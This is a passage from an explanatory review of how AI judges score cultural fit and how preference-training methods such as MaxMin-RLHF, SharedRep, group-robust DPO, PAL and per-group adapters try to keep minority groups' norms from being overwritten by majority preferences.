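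The reliability of an AI judge also depends on the community. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five African communities to score how well AI-generated illustrated stories fitted their culture, from 0 to 100. Five AI models scored the same stories. The models' scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with those of the Luo representatives in Kenya, but no model's scores correlated reliably with those of the AmaXhosa representatives in South Africa. For the Xichangana community in Mozambique, the models scored the stories 35 to 45 points higher than the representatives did.

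When an auditor compares a model before and after training, an AI judge that scores too generously does less damage than one whose scores correlate poorly with the community's. If a judge adds 40 points to both scores, the difference between them is still right, unless the scores hit the top of the scale. But a judge whose scores are unrelated to the community's can't measure the change at all. The auditor should therefore check an AI judge against people from B on disputed items before using it.

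Telling the judge to answer as a member of B can make it less accurate. Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but asking instruction-tuned models to rate as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but asking the models to rate as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. For both groups, the models' ratings were further from the real annotators' ratings than when the prompt named no group.

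Naming a country has similarly mixed effects on a model's opinions. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in several languages. They measured separately how far a prompt moved a model's answers and how much closer it brought them to the survey respondents' answers.

movement towards the group = distance to the group before − distance to the group after

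The table shows both for two of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative movement means the answers moved further from the survey.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4: size of change | GPT-5.4: movement towards the group | Qwen3-235B: size of change | Qwen3-235B: movement towards the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.128 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.166 | +0.007 | 0.169 | −0.007 |
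| Answer as if from the country | 0.193 | +0.031 | 0.216 | +0.020 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | 0.261 | +0.073 | 0.255 | +0.034 |

Most of the change was not towards the people named in the prompt. The models did best when asked for a prediction, which tests what they know about a country more than how they would treat a user from it. They also improved mostly on well-known contrasts such as religiosity, and still had difficulty with questions about trust in institutions. Since a model can give a group's answer on request without following that group's norm by default, the main test should use prompts written as people in B would write them, and a separate test should measure what the model can do on request.

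### Differences within a group

A single score for B can also hide which of its members lost something. Suppose 65% of people in B prefer the deferential message and 35% prefer the blunt one, and the model switches from always writing the deferential message to always writing the blunt one. If a test counts only the majority's choice as correct, the model's score falls from 100% to 0%. If the test uses each person's choice, agreement falls from 65% to 35%, because it includes the members of B who welcome the change. To run the second test, the auditor has to keep individual ratings instead of one label per group.

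*ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a Llama model's answers with surveys in 14 countries, describing people by up to four traits: gender, education, marital status, and whether they live in a town or the countryside. The match fell only slightly as the groups narrowed, from 81.25 out of 100 with one trait to 80.60 with all four. Some of that fall may come from the surveys, since narrower groups contain fewer respondents and their averages are noisier.

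The paper's classification of errors is more informative than these averages. It compares how much a trait changes people's answers in the survey with how much it changes the model's answers. Suppose townspeople in B choose the deferential message 10 percentage points less often than people in the countryside. If the model widens this gap to 25 points, it is stereotyping. If it narrows the gap to 2 points, it is erasing a real difference. If it makes townspeople the more deferential group, it has the direction wrong.

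Making the same comparison before and after training on A could reveal a loss that doesn't show in B's average. A model might still write deferential messages to 70% of people in B, but no longer vary them between town and countryside. Which traits to check depends on the subject and the country. On economic values, Luo and colleagues found the largest difference between genders in Australia and between town and countryside in India.

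## Training methods that try to keep both groups' preferences

A developer who finds that training on group A's preferences has displaced group B's norm can change how the model learns from the two groups. If the developer has records of who made each judgment, they can use a separate reward for each group, whereas anonymous judgments show only that people disagree. When the groups want opposite responses, the model also needs some information about the user to follow each group's own norm.

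### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, preserve disagreement without recording who disagreed. They train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the reward models that prefer y1 have a total weight equal to the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If 66% of annotators choose the blunt message, for example, reward models with 66% of the weight should rank it first. The calibration error is the average of:

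(weight of the reward models that prefer y1 − fraction of annotators who prefer y1)²

The first reward model learns from these fractions instead of majority labels. Each later model learns from the error that the earlier ones leave, and the researchers then readjust all the weights. A developer would train one policy per reward model. For each request, the developer could pick a policy at random, show responses from several policies, or let the user choose.

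In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four reward models often had a lower calibration error than is possible for any single reward model that always sides with one response. Gains levelled off at about six models. The advantage of a set over a single reward model that predicts the 66% split is that the set's policies can disagree.

Each additional reward model requires another round of fine-tuning, and the method needs several judgments of every pair. The data also gives only the fraction of people who preferred each response, without identifying them, so it can't show whether the same people hold two preferences. Suppose 30% of people want deferential refusals and 30% want religious consolation. Two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could match both figures if the second model rewarded both. If different people hold the two preferences, the policy trained on the second model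 would suit hardly anyone completely.

Some minority preferences may be harmful. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. However, this test measures only how unusual a reward model is, so it could also remove a small group's harmless norm.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, learns one reward r_u for each group u and then looks for a single policy that does as well as possible for the group it serves worst:

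maximize over π: the minimum over groups u of [average r_u(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

At each step, the algorithm computes each group's average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise the lowest one. The table shows this for the message to the uncle, leaving out the KL term.

| Message | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average if A is 70% of people | Lower of the two rewards |
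|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and blunt | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Clear and deferential | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

Average reward favours the blunt message, and MaxMin favours the deferential one.

This result depends on how the developer sets the zero point of each group's rewards. Comparisons only show the differences between rewards, so adding 2 to all of B's rewards would fit B's judgments equally well. The blunt message would then score 3 for both groups and the deferential one would score 2 for A and 4 for B, so MaxMin would choose the blunt message. One solution is to measure each group's reward relative to what that group gets from the starting model.

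*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response with others scored by the same group's standard, rather than with the joint average across groups. If two responses score 1 and 3 by group B's standard and two others score 6 and 8 by group A's, both of B's fall below the joint average of 4.5. But the one that scored 3 is above B's own average of 2, so training reinforces it.

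MaxMin doesn't need group labels if the data show which judgments came from the same person. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. With 60 simulated annotators from two groups, it put every annotator in the correct group after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B for three pairs of groups whose preferences GPT-4 simulated. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response over the base model's, judging first by one group's standard and then by the other's.

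| Pair of groups | One reward, equal groups | One reward, first group ten times larger | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| 2 | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| 3 | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin's reward models apparently learned from equal numbers of people in each group, so the first column is the fairer comparison. Compared with that column, MaxMin raised the second group's win rate by 2 to 8 points without lowering the first group's. With only 50 test prompts, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

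### How much a small group should count

MaxMin does not weight groups by size. If B made up 1% of users, MaxMin would still choose the deferential message, so 99% of users would each lose a point of reward for the other 1% to each gain one.

A developer can choose a point between the average and the worst-off group. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a standard formula from welfare economics, shown here without a small constant they add to each u:

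welfare = Σ w_i · u_i^ρ / ρ

Here u_i is how well the model serves person i, w_i is that person's weight, and ρ sets how much extra attention the worst-off get. At ρ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches MaxMin. Suppose the developer must pick one of the two messages for everyone. The average favours the deferential message only if B makes up more than half the population. At ρ = −1, B needs to make up more than a quarter, and under MaxMin a single person in B is enough.

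Someone still has to choose ρ, and *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) warns that how such methods behave depends strongly on the welfare function.

Ding and colleagues use the formula to decide whose judgments to collect when an AI system labels most of the data. Here, u_i measures how accurate person i's labels are. When they gave extra weight to a chosen group and to people whom the AI labels represented poorly, human labels for 20% of comparisons achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that correct labels for all comparisons would have brought. The preferences in these experiments were synthetic, so the results with real annotators could differ.

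### Learning what the groups have in common

A separate reward for each group throws away what the groups could teach each other. If B supplied only 100 judgments, its reward model has to learn from those 100 that people like clear messages, even though thousands of A's judgments show the same thing. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address this by splitting each reward into a shared part and a group-specific part:

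r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · (M w_u)

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and response, and each column of the matrix M represents a trait, such as clarity, bluntness or deference. The weights w_u measure how much group u cares about each trait. Training fits M to everyone's judgments, but each group has its own weights. If φ contains 1,000 numbers and there are three traits, B's 100 judgments need to determine only three weights instead of 1,000. This is the clearest attempt to use transfer while preventing overwriting, because A's data improve the model's measure of clarity without determining how much B values deference.

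Mukherjee and colleagues prove that MaxMin's separate reward estimates are suboptimal when rewards have this form. Let a group's shortfall be the reward it loses because the developer chose its policy using estimated rewards instead of true ones. If the two methods recommend different policies for the group, then with high probability:

shortfall with MaxMin − shortfall with SharedRep ≥ p_min · ξ − estimation error

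Here, p_min is the probability of the rarest prompt, and ξ is a minimum difference in reward between responses. The estimation error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The guaranteed advantage can be tiny, since p_min is only 0.0001 with 10,000 equally common prompts. The error bound behind the theorem also seems too low for very small groups, because it depends on the total number of judgments, and there would be no data for estimating the weights of a group that supplied none.

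In one experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that mainly wanted positive ones but also liked them short. In the other, a model with 1.5 billion weights solved school mathematics problems for a majority that wanted brief, correct answers and a minority that wanted detailed, correct ones. The table shows how often, by the minority's standard, each method's responses beat those of a policy trained on the true rewards.

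| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's reported gain of up to 20% in win rate is the 20.4-point difference in mathematics with a 5% minority. MaxMin won in mathematics with minorities of 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data for its own reward model and the shared traits became a restriction. But SharedRep's win rate was lower at 20% than at 1%, although it had far more minority data to learn from, so some of these differences may reflect variation between training runs. The groups were also simulated, using formulas that built in a common trait.

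SharedRep still trains the policy for the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this is the group whose ideal policy gives the most varied responses. A group may therefore count as worst off because its preferences are weak, even if the model serves it well.

### Putting the group in the prompt

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to DPO, so they don't need separate reward models. If D_g is the data from group g, the objective is:

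minimize over π: the maximum over groups g of the DPO loss on D_g

The algorithm gives each group a weight and repeatedly multiplies it by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Groups with higher losses therefore get more influence on the next update. Suppose A's loss is 0.4, B's is 0.8, both weights start at 0.5 and η is 0.5. After one round, B's weight is 0.55, and it would reach 0.88 after ten rounds if the losses stayed the same. The algorithm also corrects for the groups' sizes, so having fewer judgments doesn't by itself reduce a group's influence.

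Weighting alone can't resolve a direct contradiction between the groups' judgments. Ramesh and colleagues also name the group in the prompt, which lets the model learn a different answer for each group. The developer then needs to know the user's group whenever the model answers.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of the method that uses a squared-error loss, training Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with the same training without group weights, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. During training, the algorithm raised the weights of two countries that had started out behind. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally easy to learn. It can also lower average performance, so they suggest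 a version that balances average performance against performance for the worst-served group.

Training with group labels can teach a model stereotypes. In this experiment, the preferred response was always the country's most popular answer, so the model learned to treat everyone from Egypt as a typical Egyptian. Halpern and colleagues object to fixed groups for this reason, pointing out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

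Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let each person belong to several groups and learn a single policy that takes all of them into account. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, but the number of comparisons their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though faster if the smallest group is rare. For each group, the method aims to ensure that no fixed mix of responses would beat the policy by much in that group's comparisons. Because each group has its own benchmark, a group that is hard to please doesn't automatically dominate training.

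The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They measured distortion, which is the satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed mix of coffees divided by the satisfaction it got from the policy, so lower is better. The worst-served of six overlapping groups had an average distortion of 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with a method that serves everyone the same mix. Serving all four coffees equally often, without any training, gave 1.12. Training on everyone's preferences raised overall satisfaction but lowered it for several groups, which is a clear case of interference measured with human ratings. However, choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing text, and the researchers generated the training comparisons from the ratings.

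### When cultural training flattens differences

A model given the user's country may still give everyone the same answer. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion weights on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer as particular people, described by details such as country, age, sex and education. After training, the answers matched those of real people better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but also became much more uniform.

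| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers for people from different countries, out of 100 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Number of answer options used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |

The first row compares people from different countries, so the fall means that differences between countries shrank. Variety within each country must also have shrunk, because the models used little more than one option per question. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much", although 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat". For one Nigerian profile, the match with real answers fell in every model family.

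When someone's country and age are weak predictors of their opinion, choosing a common or middling answer is a safe way for a model to score well. Its average match score can therefore rise as it loses the differences that cultural training was supposed to teach. Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and offer no remedy, so it is unclear how group-robust DPO would do. Belief-conditioned training and pairwise calibration are more promising here because they target the whole spread of answers, but neither has been tested for this problem.

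### Learning each person's mix

Developers can avoid group labels by learning from the user's own choices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, represent each person as a weighted mix of a few typical sets of preferences, called prototypes. One version gives person i the reward:

r_i(x, y) = f(y) · Σ_k w_ik g_k(x)

The function f describes the response, g_k(x) represents prototype k's preferences for responses to prompt x, and w_ik is the weight of that prototype for person i. The developer trains f and the prototypes on everyone's judgments, then keeps them fixed and estimates only the weights for a new user.

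Suppose one prototype gives blunt messages a reward of 1 and deferential ones −1, and the other does the reverse. Someone who weights the first prototype 0.3 and the second 0.7 would give the blunt message −0.4 and the deferential one 0.4, and choose the deferential one 69% of the time. A person living anywhere, in any group, could have these weights.

PAL predicted choices between summaries with 92.8% accuracy for people in the training data. For new people, it reached 91.6% after ten comparisons each, while ordinary DPO, which doesn't adapt to individuals, reached 55.4%. But Chen and colleagues used a version of the data in which one group always prefers longer summaries and the other always prefers shorter ones. Real norms are harder to infer from ten choices than a preference about length, and PAL would still be a poor fit for someone whose preferences don't resemble any mix of the prototypes.

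*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* acknowledges that personalization could reinforce users' prejudices, discourage them from changing their minds, or teach a model how to manipulate them. It proposes letting tone, length and level of detail follow the user's preferences, adding safeguards such as user control for value-laden subjects, and keeping factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. The paper also notes that a single model for everyone can make people's opinions more alike.

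These limits work well for the uncle's message, because a deferential refusal harms nobody. They are harder to apply to advice on arranged marriage, where following a family's norm could help some users and put pressure on others.

### Separate adapters and merged models

Developers can also train a separate low-rank adapter on each group's judgments and switch adapters depending on who is asking. Training one group's adapter later can't change another's, as long as the underlying model stays the same. Using many adapters need not take a prohibitive amount of storage or computation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites a system that serves thousands of adapters at once on a single graphics processor.

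Like separate layers for each language, separate adapters keep one group's training data from helping another group. To keep some of that benefit, a developer could first train one adapter on everyone's judgments and then add a small one for each group, similar to SharedRep. A separate adapter also doesn't guarantee a better fit. In the experiment with adapters for ten cultures, a culture's own adapter often did worse than another culture's.

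Merging the adapters into one model removes the need to know the user's group, but it can cancel norms on which the groups differ. In the earlier example, one weight controls clarity and another controls bluntness. If training on A changes them by (2, 1) and training on B changes them by (2, −1), the average change is (2, 0), so the merged model becomes clearer but no more or less blunt. If A counts for 70% of the average, the change is (2, 0.4), and the model adopts a milder form of the majority's norm. Real merges are less predictable, as the collapse of merged coding and mathematics models showed, so a developer would need to test them on the disagreement set.

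### Which failure each method prevents

Even if a method stops the majority from deciding every answer, the next round of training could still overwrite B's norm, or the method could give both groups a compromise that neither would choose.

| Method | What the developer must know | Prevents majority dominance | Prevents forgetting in later training | Prevents loss of local norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
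| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Several people's judgments of each pair | Yes, if users get responses from the whole set | No | Partly, since each norm can appear in some responses |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Who made each judgment, or their group | Yes | Only if later training still uses B's reward | Not when groups want opposite responses |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Each annotator's group | Yes, with the clearest gains for very small groups | Only if later training still uses B's reward | Not when groups want opposite responses |
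| Group-robust DPO | The annotator's group and the user's | Yes | Only if later training still includes B's data | Yes, if the label changes the answer |
| PAL | Who made each judgment, and some of the user's choices | Yes, if the prototypes include the minority's preferences | Only if the prototypes stay fixed | Yes, if the system uses the personal reward to choose responses |
| Separate adapters | The annotator's group and the user's | Yes | Yes, if the underlying model stays fixed | Yes, given enough data from the group |
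| One merged model | The annotator's group | Depends on the merging weights | No | No, because opposite changes cancel |

Only separate adapters protect against forgetting by design. Like replay, the other methods need the earlier group's data or reward in every later training round. Layer steering can recover some local answers after training, but it also requires knowing when to give those answers.
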